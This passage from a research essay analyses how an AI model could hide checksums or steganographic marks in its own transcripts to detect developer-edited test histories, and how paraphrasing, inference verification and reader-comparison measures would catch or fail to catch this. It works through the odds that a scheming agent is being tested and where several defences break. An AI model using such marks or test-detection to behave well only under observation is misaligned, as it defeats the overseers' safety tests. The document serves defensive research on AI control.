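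The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. The model must therefore look back at the question at that point, rather than rely only on a suspicion it formed while writing. The researchers also split the swap's effect into the part that overlapped with the signals for surprise and uncertainty and the part that did not. Only the part that did not overlap changed the verdict, and it changed it as much as the whole swap did. So the model's reported judgement and its unreported recognition appear to work differently.

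These experiments show that information the model saves while reading the question affects its verdict. They are weaker evidence that this information is an intention. The swap replaced everything the model had saved about the question, including what the user had asked for. In the first experiment, the model was in effect looking at an answer about some other food to a request about haggis, which would make any careful reader suspicious. A stored plan better explains the result before the swap in the second experiment, where the model suspected the text even though haggis is a good answer to a question about foods. Even there, an abrupt opening such as "Haggis is" might have made the model suspicious.

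If the mechanism works as G. and Lindsey propose, a model checking its own transcript would need no memory of the first reading and no secret key. The saved results come entirely from the text and the weights, so a later copy that read the same question would form the same plan. But the plan in these tests covered only a topic, which would stay the same if a developer changed a file name or removed a warning. G. and Lindsey also used short, simple prompts, and they don't know how the recognition works when a model's own words alternate with long tool results and documents, as they do in an agent's transcript.

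### Newer models

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track prefill awareness in their most advanced models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its tests of that model, reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility here means going along with planted text, which is closer to resistance than to detection, and the two were almost unrelated in the earlier models. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 says it suspects a test significantly more often than earlier models did. A model can suspect a test for many reasons besides an edited history, so neither result shows how well Sonnet 5 recognises its own words.

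### What a hidden mark would add

The biggest difference would be in how confidently a model could conclude that a history was genuine. Suppose that half of the histories a model reads are edited, and that it catches 35 percent of the edits with no false alarms, as Opus 4.5 did with planted reasoning. When it notices nothing, the chance that the history is edited is still

0.65 / (0.65 + 1) = 39 percent

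A model that misbehaved whenever it noticed no edits would often do so in a test. An intact 8-bit mark would lower the chance that it was in a test to 1 in 257, or 0.4 percent, because an editor who did not know about the mark would reproduce it by luck once in 256 times. Without a mark, the chance would be about 5 percent if the model detected 95 percent of edits, as Opus 4.5 did under the strongest prompting. The mark would also matter less if edits were rare. If one history in a hundred were edited, a model that caught 35 percent of edits and noticed none would have about a 0.65 percent chance of being in a test, even without a mark.

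A developer can also make it much harder for a model to recognize edits by their style. When Wang and colleagues gave the forging model five of Opus 4.5's genuine answers to imitate, detection of reasoning edits fell from about a third to 6 percent, and detection of the other two kinds of edit fell to zero. The forging model was also Opus 4.5, so a mark would have exposed these forgeries only if it was tied to the particular conversation.

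Separate marks on each message would also show which message someone had changed, even if they changed only a number or a file name. A number or file name has no style, and the new one may be something the model could easily have written.

Another weakness of recognition by content is that a model can disown things it really did. In one comparison on SWE-bench, Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful transcripts. A scheming model judging by content might likewise mistake its first real misdeed for a planted one and stop misbehaving. With an intact mark, it would know the misdeed was its own, and the people relying on the model would lose the benefit of that mistake.

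Unlike checking for hidden marks, recognition by style and content requires no preparation, so a model can use it on an unmarked transcript. It also leaves no pattern in the text for a developer to find.

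## Attempts to detect hidden marks

A hidden mark leaves a pattern in the text, so a developer could try to find it. Searching directly is difficult because the developer doesn't know the scheme, and Christ and colleagues proved that some marks can't be detected without the key. One recent proposal is instead to recompute how a text was produced, and another is to compare what different readers can do with it. Their designers had threats other than self-authentication in mind.

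### Recomputing every word

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of the servers that run a model and wants to smuggle out its weights by hiding them, a little at a time, in the model's ordinary replies.

The defence relies on a sampler's random choices being repeatable. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat each draw and should get the same word. A message can be hidden only in choices that could have gone another way, and a fixed seed leaves very few of them.

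In the proposed system, a trusted log records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server, which the thief doesn't control, picks logged replies at random and runs each one, with its prompt, through a trusted copy of the model. This takes a single pass, which is faster than generating the reply again and gives the model's probabilities at every position. The server then checks each word against the draw determined by the seed.

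The match is never perfect because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how busy it is. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 5 percent of the points in the replies had more than one next word. For Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, the figure was 0.2 percent.

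The check therefore has to allow for noise. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60 percent, "overcast" 30 percent and "bright" 10 percent. One common kind of sampler lays these end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so "grey" covers 0 to 0.6, "overcast" 0.6 to 0.9 and "bright" the rest. If the seed gives 0.61, the sampler picks "overcast". The server would also accept "grey", because a little noise could move the boundary at 0.6 past 0.61. It would flag "bright", because ordinary noise could not move the boundary at 0.9 down to 0.61.

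If the server would accept any of *k* words at some position, the thief can hide at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is one bit for two words and zero for one.

The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. They claim that a thief would have to smuggle data out at least 100 times more slowly to go unnoticed. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden data fell below 0.5 percent of what a free choice of words could carry, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is 10⁻² in the abstract but 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. The limit on hidden data assumes the worst case, in which the thief knows the seed and exploits every acceptable alternative. However, a thief might find prompts that offer more alternatives than the ones tested.

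These limits are suited to guarding against the theft of model weights, which can take up a terabyte, but a mark needs only about a byte. A free choice of token carries roughly 16 bits, and 0.5 percent of that is 0.08 bits. In the worst case, a tampered server could therefore still fit an 8-bit mark into 100 tokens.

### Why a mark from the weights would pass

The check detects when a server departs from the model's own probabilities, so it misses a mark that comes from the weights. Suppose a model has learned to choose between "grey" and "overcast" according to a checksum of its previous message, and assigns a 99 percent probability to the word the checksum selects. The verification server runs the same weights on the same previous message, so it computes the same probability. With the same seed, it also picks the same word, and the reply passes.

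Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote. Their scheme protects against tampered software, but not against a model whose "intended behavior" reveals its weights. The term covers any behaviour the weights produce when the software runs correctly, even if the developer never wanted it.

The check would also fail to detect when a model reads back its own mark. If a broken mark made the model behave well, recomputing its reply from the edited transcript would produce the same good behaviour.

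To expose the mark, the developer would need to compare the model with a version that lacks it. An earlier version might work, but any two versions differ in many word choices because one has had more training. Lopsided probabilities in the verification server's calculations would be only weak evidence of a mark, since models often give one word a very high probability for reasons nobody understands.

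The scheme also requires that nobody can choose the seed. Someone who could try seeds until one gave the words they wanted would pass every check, because each word would match its seed.

Rinberg and colleagues compare their check to an extremely brittle watermark that is present in every honest output and destroyed by any deviation. A developer could use it to confirm that nobody had altered an agent's messages since the model wrote them. This comes close to the open verification that might be useful to an honest model, but the model would have to rely on the developer to run the check and report the result truthfully.

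### Comparing two readers

Steganography is usually defined by comparing a suspect text statistically with innocent text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't work for a model's reasoning, because nobody has a collection of reasoning known to be innocent. They instead look at how the text affects readers' decisions. A hidden message should improve the decisions of a reader who can decode it more than those of a reader who can't.

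Their measure involves two readers. The receiver may know the hidden scheme, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt a task chosen by the auditor, with and without the suspect text. Let *X* be the information they always have, *Z* the suspect text and *Y* the correct answer. For a reader *V*, let *U*ᵥ be the best average score that reader can achieve. The text's value to that reader is

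*I*ᵥ = *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of at most 1. This gap is the share of the text's value to the receiver that the sentinel cannot get from the text.

For self-authentication, the task could be to tell whether a history has been edited. Suppose half of the histories are edited, so both readers score 50 percent without seeing the text. A model with an 8-bit mark recognises every genuine history and misses one edit in 256, so it scores 99.8 percent. The sentinel judges by style, catches 35 percent of the edits and raises no false alarms, so it scores 67.5 percent. The model gains 49.8 percentage points from seeing the text and the sentinel gains 17.5, so the gap is 32.3 points and the normalised gap is 0.65.

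The measure can work even where statistical detection fails. Anwar and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the task is to tell texts with hidden content from innocent ones, and the receiver always succeeds. The normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the two kinds of text differ statistically. If they don't differ at all, the sentinel can only guess and the gap reaches its maximum.

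### Tests of the measure

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted. In the simplest test, the receiver read a model's reasoning in plain English, while the sentinel read a version with a varying share of its words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When both readers were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all were. This confirms that the measure responds to hidden information, but the receiver did not have to decode anything in this test.

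A more realistic test used models trained with reinforcement learning to track a coin using code words. One wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". With a sentinel that had not been trained on the code words, the normalised gap was 0.70 for the two-word code and 0.92 for the four-word code. The gap for the four-word code fell to 0.29 when the sentinel was the model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon". The gap was close to zero when both readers were the same model.

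GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher from 2,000 to 6,000 examples, and the gap grew with the number of examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, possibly because related models have similar output patterns that help them decode each other's text. A close relative of the suspect model may therefore be a poor sentinel for detecting a private mark, since it might read the mark too.

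The measure did not flag a code that any capable model could read. In a test, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without mentioning nationality. An untrained model and the trained one both predicted the loan decisions from these summaries with 88 percent accuracy.

Another test used six codes planted in loan summaries, such as capital letters in headings or a choice between "employment" and "job". The gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points across the six codes. But the gap for capital letters was too large because the unfamiliar layout had confused the sentinel. When the sentinel first rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent. So a gap can also appear because the sentinel is worse at reading the text.

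Some models recognise their own style, so the suspect model might be better than the sentinel at spotting edits to its own transcripts even if it uses no hidden mark. Edits that don't affect style, such as a changed number, would be a fairer test.

The auditor must also choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gap can be zero when a hidden message is useful only together with something the auditor left out. A checksum, for example, is useless without the text it protects. If the checksum of message 12 were hidden in message 13, an auditor who showed the readers only message 13 would find no gap.

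The most serious difficulty is sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that sandbagging is harder here than in ordinary tests, because the receiver has to match the sentinel's performance without knowing how good the sentinel is. But a model hiding a mark could judge the edits by their style and ignore the mark.

### Matched histories

A hidden mark is useful to a model only if it affects what the model does. A developer could test for that effect without decoding anything:

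1. Collect genuine transcripts of the model at work. Stop each one just before a chance to misbehave, such as an opportunity to alter a software test so that faulty code passes.
2. Make a second version of each transcript in which another model rewords some of the tested model's messages without changing their meaning.
3. Let fresh copies of the model continue from both versions, and count how often they misbehave.

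Rewording a model's history would break any mark that depended on the exact words, even one that nobody could find without the key. If the model misbehaves only when its mark is intact, it should misbehave more often after untouched histories than after reworded ones.

A difference would show that the model's behavior depends on the wording of its history as well as the meaning. This would make safety tests that edit transcripts less reliable, whatever the cause. But it would not prove that the model uses a mark. The rewording may have accidentally changed the meaning, which Anwar and colleagues found thorough paraphrasing often does. The model may have noticed that the style was not its own. The reworded history might also sound more careful, and the model might continue in that manner.

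The developer could separate these explanations by varying the amount of rewording. Changing one word breaks a checksum as surely as changing a hundred, while meaning, style and tone should generally shift more as more words change. If replacing one word per message with a synonym affected the model's behavior as much as a complete rewording, a fragile mark would become a much more likely explanation.

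The developer could also put an unrelated model in the sentinel's role and give it the same pairs of histories. If its behavior changed by the same amount, the cause would probably be the texts themselves rather than a private mark.

Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that there is no mark. The mark might survive rewording, or something else in the transcripts might lead the model to treat both versions as a test and behave well. The model might also not be inclined to misbehave in the particular way the transcripts allowed.

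### How many trials it would take

Suppose the model misbehaves after 10 percent of the untouched histories and 5 percent of the reworded ones. The usual formula for comparing two independent groups gives the number of histories needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The developer would need about 860 runs in total. A 90 percent chance of detection would take about 580 histories in each group. The histories within each group should all be different, because the developer would learn much less about the model's general behavior from running the same 43 histories ten times each.

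Matching could reduce the number needed. If every history that led to misconduct when reworded also did so when untouched, about 155 pairs would be enough. Matching would make almost no difference if the outcomes within each pair were unrelated.

Adding the unrelated model would require more histories. If that model misbehaved 5 percent of the time in both versions, the developer would need about 730 histories per version for each model to show that the two models responded differently.

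Rare misconduct is much harder to study. Detecting a change from 0.5 to 1 percent would take about 4,700 histories per version. A developer could count several kinds of behaviour in the same runs, but testing 20 of them at the 5 percent level would produce one false alarm on average if the rewording had no effect.

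## Experiments on how much hidden information survives paraphrasing

A developer who cannot find a hidden mark can still try to destroy it. The usual tool is a paraphraser, a second model that rewords the agent's messages before the agent rereads them. The developer does not need to know the code, or even whether there is one. Wartime censors reworded telegrams for the same reason, but a developer can also measure how much hidden information survives.

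### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, devised a way to measure how well this defence works. They first showed that hiding steps of its reasoning in its choice of words could help a model. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a biography of the user that made the user's views hard to work out, then asked it political questions. When the model had no room to reason, its answers matched the user's views 54 percent of the time. After they trained it to record one intermediate step in its choice of opening sentence, the figure was 80 percent. Random opening sentences gave no such gain.

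In the main test, a model answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string from the new version. GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing, since a defence that ruined them would be useless. The test used 256 general instructions and 254 maths problems.

Roger and Greenblatt wrote six hiding schemes themselves instead of training a model to hide information well. The schemes could use ordinary programs and other models, and were probably stronger than anything a model of the time could manage alone. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which in many of the tests reworded text from a stronger model, GPT-4. They chose a weaker paraphraser because one as capable as the suspect model might understand the hidden message and carry it over.

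The experiments compared two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. In the first, it had to reword the answer and keep its meaning. In the second, it also saw the question and had to keep only what was relevant. Several schemes hid multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that harmed the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

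Roger and Greenblatt conclude that it would be very difficult to get more than 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte past a paraphraser if it is given the question and a separate check penalises answers that look odd. The check matters because a paraphraser can't safely reword text it can't interpret. For instance, invented abbreviations often got through because the paraphraser couldn't distinguish them from real ones. Even with the check, a scheme that avoided looking suspicious passed about 2 bits per answer.

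Adding GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 as a paraphraser raised the cost by about 5 percent, at October 2023 prices, and the waiting time by about 50 percent. Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of the maths answers, but it lowered the score on general instructions by 8 percent. Roger and Greenblatt expect a larger loss where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

### What this means for a checksum

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 32-bit checksum needs about 11 kilobytes of text, or roughly 1,800 English words. Few of an agent's messages are that long. An 8-bit mark needs only about 450 words.

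These figures are averages, and the hidden bits may not arrive evenly. Roger and Greenblatt counted a message only if the decoder recovered all of it. If each message has *n* bits and a share *f* of messages come through whole, their estimate of the capacity is approximately

C = *fn* − H(*f*)

where H(*f*) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability *f*. For 30-bit messages and an *f* of 8 percent, this gives 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 bits per answer. An average of 2 bits can therefore mean that one answer in 12 delivers its entire message and the rest deliver nothing. A model that marked every message in this way would still find an intact mark now and then.

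Small amounts of hidden information also add up over a long transcript. Suppose each of 50 messages carries one bit that depends on all earlier messages, and someone edits message 12. Each of the 38 later bits then has an even chance of being wrong, so an editor who didn't know about the mark would match them all about once in 275 billion tries. Rewording would make the bits less reliable, but using more of them would compensate. If 60 percent still came out right, 225 bits would be enough to put a genuine history three standard deviations above chance.

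Paraphrasing damages a hidden checksum in two ways. It can change the words that carry the checksum, as it can with any hidden message, and it also changes the text that the checksum has to match. If the model computed the checksum from exact wording, the check would fail even if every hidden bit survived.

To survive paraphrasing, the mark would have to depend on things that rewording preserves, such as file names, numbers and the order of events. It would not detect a change of style, but it could still reveal a false account of what the agent had done, which many safety tests insert. No experiment has tested whether a model could compute such a mark.

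### How rewording damages the text

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on newer models, using the six codes they had planted in loan summaries. Each code indicated whether to accept or reject the applicant, and a trained model read it correctly every time before the summaries were paraphrased.

They compared a light paraphraser with a thorough one. They told the light one to keep the structure and every detail, and the thorough one to preserve only the meaning and disrupt formatting, word choice, sentence structure and unusual characters. The table shows how often the trained model still made the right decision. Chance is about 50 percent.

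| What carried the code | Before | Light paraphraser | Thorough paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first code | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser removed only one of the six codes, although the codes were simple and had no repetition to protect them. The thorough paraphraser disrupted four. Its result of 38 percent for "employment" or "job" is worse than guessing, so it may have reversed part of the signal instead of erasing it. Neither paraphraser did much to the two codes that were based on meaning, because a paraphraser that keeps the meaning of a text must also keep a code that consists of that meaning.

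The thorough paraphraser also damaged the summaries. A model that compared the versions found altered content in 16 percent of the thorough rewrites and 3 percent of the light ones. The figure "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and "12 years" became "a decade and a half". Annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, so an agent reading its own notes could act on a figure 12 times too large.

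Anwar and colleagues gave another model summaries with no code in them, and thorough rewording lowered its overall accuracy only from 69 to 66 percent. But the rewording also made the model more likely to accept applicants, because vaguer language had removed some of the unfavorable information. It correctly accepted 74 percent of those who deserved it, up from 71, but correctly rejected only 59 percent of those who did not, down from 67. A safety team that reworded an agent's history in this way might similarly weaken the evidence of a problem and then blame the agent for missing it.

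A code that a model developed during training might be less tidy than these planted ones and easier to break. Loan summaries also offer more ways to hide information in the meaning than a page of arithmetic does. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against such a code.

### Training a model on reworded reasoning

Paraphrasing can also help show whether a model depends on a hidden code. If the model needs information carried by its exact wording, rewording should make it perform worse. In 2025, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* applied this idea to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

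The researchers collected 10,000 examples of the model's reasoning that led to correct maths answers and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. They then took two copies of the base model, the version of Claude before it learned to reason at length, and trained one on the original examples and the other on the reworded ones. The two copies reached very similar accuracy on a standard set of maths problems. Anthropic concluded that hidden reasoning did not play a significant part in the model's maths.

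The reasoning itself did matter. Copies of a smaller model did poorly when the researchers trained them to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 instead of reasoning. The researchers also tried deleting words at random, which should break a delicate code. Deleting 5 percent of the words lowered the smaller model's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20 percent lowered it much more. The loss was about the same for the original and the reworded text, so it probably came from the damage to ordinary sentences.

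Anwar and colleagues argue that this test is hard to interpret whatever its result. If the two copies perform equally well, the original model may have had no code, the code may have survived the rewording, or the base model may have failed to learn the code from either set of examples. If the copy trained on reworded examples does worse, the paraphraser may have removed useful content. Anthropic had raised some of these problems itself. Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic used the method again in evaluating Claude Opus 4.6 and was the only leading developer to have published such a test.

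In any case, the result provides little evidence about self-authentication. A mark used to check the transcript would not help a model solve equations, so removing it would not lower the model's maths score. A more relevant test would compare how the model behaves after an original history and after a reworded version of it.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a reader suggested rewording each part of the reasoning while the model was still working, so that it never saw its original words again. This would be closer to what a developer would do to an agent. Anthropic had tried something similar and found that just asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without rewording any of it, lowered its accuracy by 7 percent. A drop in performance under live paraphrasing would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden code.

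Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. This is a reason to repeat such tests on each new model, though it isn't evidence of a hidden code.

### Telling the paraphraser what to remove

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built hidden channels that survive ordinary paraphrasing. Zhou and May presented one in *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) and tested a defence against it. They told the paraphraser which pattern carried the message and asked it to flatten that pattern while keeping the rest of the meaning.

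They tried this on 198 graduate-level science questions with three open models. The hidden messages averaged four or five bits, and the receiver succeeded only if it recovered every bit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate fell from 99 percent under ordinary paraphrasing to 41 percent. It fell from 92 to 20 percent with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and from 89 to 20 percent with MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

Even with the defence, the receiver got 62 to 73 percent of the individual bits right, where guessing would give about 50. Over a long transcript, that is enough to tell a marked history from an unmarked one. Zhou and May also tested the defence on only one pattern and one set of questions, and they gave the paraphraser information that a developer looking for an unknown mark would not have. A developer could try to remove every pattern it could think of, but Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting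 that heavily would damage the content.

Ordinary paraphrasing was also less effective against marks in the wording than Roger and Greenblatt's results suggest. When Zhou and May hid messages in set phrases, the receiver recovered 76 to 90 percent of the messages from paraphrased science answers and 12 to 78 percent from paraphrased answers to maths problems. One possible reason is that the paraphraser was the same model that had hidden the message, whereas Roger and Greenblatt preferred a weaker one.

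In another test, Zhou and May switched from having models reword their own maths answers to having MiMo-V2.5-Pro reword them. The share of hidden messages that survived paraphrasing rose by 29 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who doesn't measure a paraphraser's effect could therefore choose one that removes very little hidden information.

A paraphraser can also learn what to remove. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to reword the reasoning of the model that used four code words to track a coin. They rewarded it for making the text as useful to a reader that did not know the code as to the original model, and penalised it if the original model's answer changed. This nearly closed the gap between the two readers. The paraphraser translated the code into plain language, so the developer could have read the hidden content.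 But the training needed a known task with right answers and a reader that did not know the code. For a hidden mark, the task could be to tell genuine histories from edited ones, though a model could defeat the training by pretending it can't tell them apart.

### Code, figures and tool calls

Paraphrasing works because ordinary prose can say the same thing in many ways, but much of an agent's transcript is less flexible. A tool call needs the right name and the right values in the right format, and a file path can fail if one letter changes. Numbers have no synonyms, as Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries showed. A developer will usually have to leave such items unchanged, which also preserves any information the agent hid in its choice of them.

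Roger and Greenblatt give two reasons why a paraphraser fails on technical text. One is that it sometimes does not understand the text well enough. For example, a program may call two functions one after the other, and only someone who knows the whole program can tell whether swapping them would break it. A paraphraser that suspected the order of the calls encoded a hidden message would not know whether it could safely swap them.

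In other cases, the paraphraser can interpret the text but can't produce a replacement. An agent that writes encryption software may have to choose a large prime number, and the choice could hide a message. A weaker model paraphrasing the code might recognise this but be unable to find another suitable prime. Even the choice of an example in an essay can cause this problem if the paraphraser can't find another that fits.

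Paraphrasing gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than the model its developer trusts to rewrite its text. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A weak paraphraser could lose more of the meaning of such text, or copy phrases it could not interpret.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest reducing the agent's choices instead. A developer could require prime numbers from a standard library, prefer the most familiar examples, and enforce coding rules that fix the order of steps when several orders would work. This would leave less room for hidden information, but it would also rule out some good solutions. An agent could still hide information in its choice of tools, as the watermarks in agents' actions do.

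As a simple safeguard, a program could check that every number, name and file path in the original also appears in the reworded version. This would have caught the change from "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", but not the change from annual expenses to monthly ones, because the number was still correct.

A value can hide information only if the agent was free to choose it. If the user named the file or the tool returned the number, an exact copy carries no message from the agent. The developer can therefore concentrate on values the agent chose.

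### Other ways to destroy a mark

The table compares paraphrasing with other methods of removing hidden information, some of which take much less compute. The entry for regeneration draws partly on Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, and the other entries follow from how the methods work.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping invisible characters | Characters that print nothing or imitate other letters | Every visible choice of words and layout | Occasional damage to text that needs them |
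| Reformatting code | Choices of spacing, line breaks and layout | Names, comments, order of steps and method | The transcript may no longer match the agent's files |
| Summarising | Most of the wording and much of the detail | The facts and decisions in the summary | Lost detail and an extra model call |
| Truncating | Everything in the deleted part | Everything in the rest | Lost information and repeated work |
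| Regenerating with another model | Nearly all of the first model's choices | Any answer or action that the developer keeps | Lower quality if the second model is weaker |

Invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen, and letters that look identical to those of another alphabet are the easiest hidden marks to remove. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model learned to use such look-alikes to get around a filter that banned certain symbols. An ordinary program can remove or replace these characters without interpreting the text, but it needs exceptions because Persian spelling and some emoji use invisible characters, and Russian words need Russian letters.

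Programmers already use formatting tools that put code into a standard layout without changing what it does. But many tools that agents use to edit code search the file for an exact passage. If the developer reformats the code in the transcript but not in the file, the agent will quote a passage that the file doesn't contain, and the edit will fail. The developer would have to reformat both.

Summarizing a transcript removes far more than rewording it does, and developers already use summaries to keep long transcripts short. But an agent that writes its own summary can put a new mark in it, so another model would have to write the summary. That model might not know which details the agent will need. For example, it might leave out the agent's finding that a particular repair doesn't work, and the agent could then try the same repair again.

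Truncating a transcript requires no computation and removes every mark in the deleted part, including marks carried by meaning or code. It leaves the remaining messages unchanged, so their marks would fail only if they also depend on the deleted text.

A developer could also delete only the agent's reasoning and keep its actions. This should lower accuracy less than preventing the agent from reasoning at all, because it has already used the deleted reasoning to decide what to do, although it may have to work some things out again. When Zhou and May made models answer without any reasoning, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and by 28 to 43 points on the maths problems.

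Regenerating the text with another model removes the most hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 Turbo write its own reasoning for maths problems and then attached GPT-4's final answer. In another version, they showed GPT-3.5 Turbo that answer as a hint before it wrote the reasoning. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the paraphrased answers to both versions and to answers with the reasoning removed. When the paraphraser could see the question, paraphrasing kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the judges' scores reflected how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct.

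An agent's past actions are harder to regenerate than its explanations. If a second model chose a different command at step 12, the recorded result would no longer match the command, and the developer would have to rerun the task from that step. The second model would then do much of the work, and the developer would lose most of the benefit of using the stronger original model.

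## What a rewritten history reveals to the model

Paraphrasing can break a hidden mark, but the model can detect the break. How much it learns from this depends on what the developer did to the rest of the transcript. If every mark is broken, the model learns nothing from any one of them. If the developer reworded only some messages, the model can identify the genuine ones by their surviving marks. Rewording can also change a message's style, which some models notice without any mark.

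### What a broken mark is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something after new evidence. Suppose an agent hides an 8-bit checksum in each of its messages, and a developer who doesn't know this changes the substance of 10 percent of them. An edited message passes the check by chance one time in 256, or about 0.4 percent of the time. Suppose also that an unedited message fails 2 percent of the time because the agent sometimes miswrites or misreads the mark.

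Before checking a message, the agent should put the chance that the developer edited it at 10 percent. If the message fails, the rule gives

P(edited | fail) = (0.1 × 0.996) / (0.1 × 0.996 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 85 percent

In other words, out of 1,000 messages, about 100 edited ones and 18 unedited ones fail. If the message passes, the rule gives

P(edited | pass) = (0.1 × 0.0039) / (0.1 × 0.0039 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.04 percent

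If the developer paraphrases every message, edited or not, marks survive only by luck. Edited and unedited messages then fail the check equally often, so the agent's estimate stays at 10 percent whether a message passes or fails.

If the developer paraphrases only half of the unedited messages, about 457 of them fail along with the 100 edited ones. A message that fails then has only an 18 percent chance of being an edited one, which makes failures almost useless to the agent. About 443 messages still pass, and each has a 0.09 percent chance of being an edited one, so passes are nearly as reliable as before.

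| Share of unedited messages paraphrased | Chance of an edit after a failure | Chance of an edit after a pass | Share of all messages that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.04% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.09% | 44% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 99% | 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

The same numbers apply to a paraphraser that rewords every message but leaves some marks valid. If it leaves a tenth of the marks valid, it helps the agent exactly as much as a paraphraser that removes the mark from every message it rewords but skips a tenth of the genuine messages.

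Developers also have to paraphrase transcripts outside of tests. If they did so only when testing the agent, a history full of broken marks would be a sure sign of a test.

### What the example assumes

The 2 percent error rate is optimistic, given how often models have made mistakes with hidden information in experiments. If the agent got its own mark wrong 30 percent of the time, a failure would raise the chance of an edit to only 27 percent. A pass would still lower it to 0.06 percent. The agent's errors cause many false alarms, but they don't make a forger more likely to match the mark by luck.

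The example also treats each message separately, whereas real edits would probably cluster in a few transcripts. Suppose one transcript in ten is a test, and each test changes a single message out of 50. At least one mark would fail by mistake in 64 percent of untouched transcripts, so a failure would raise the chance that a transcript is a test only from 10 to 15 percent. If all 50 marks passed, that chance would drop to 0.04 percent. About a third of untouched transcripts would pass in full, so a scheming agent would have plenty of opportunities to misbehave with little risk of being in a test.

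Another assumption is that the developer chooses which messages to paraphrase without regard to their content. If the developer reworded only the messages that a monitor had flagged, the broken marks would show the agent which ones had been flagged.

The edited messages in the example carry no valid marks, but some of them might if the developer had the agent write the false text. If half of the edited messages had valid marks, a pass would lower the chance that the history was edited only to about 5 percent, even if the developer left every genuine message alone. Having the agent write the false text would take less effort than paraphrasing everything, but it would fail for text that the agent refuses to write or for marks that depend on the whole conversation.

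### Rewording by another model

An agent may not need a mark to notice that someone has reworded its messages. Wang and colleagues tested this with the false text they had planted in conversations about trivial preferences. The tested model had written that text, and the researchers had four other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2) reword it in a different voice while keeping the same position. A check confirmed that the rewording almost never changed which option the text favoured.

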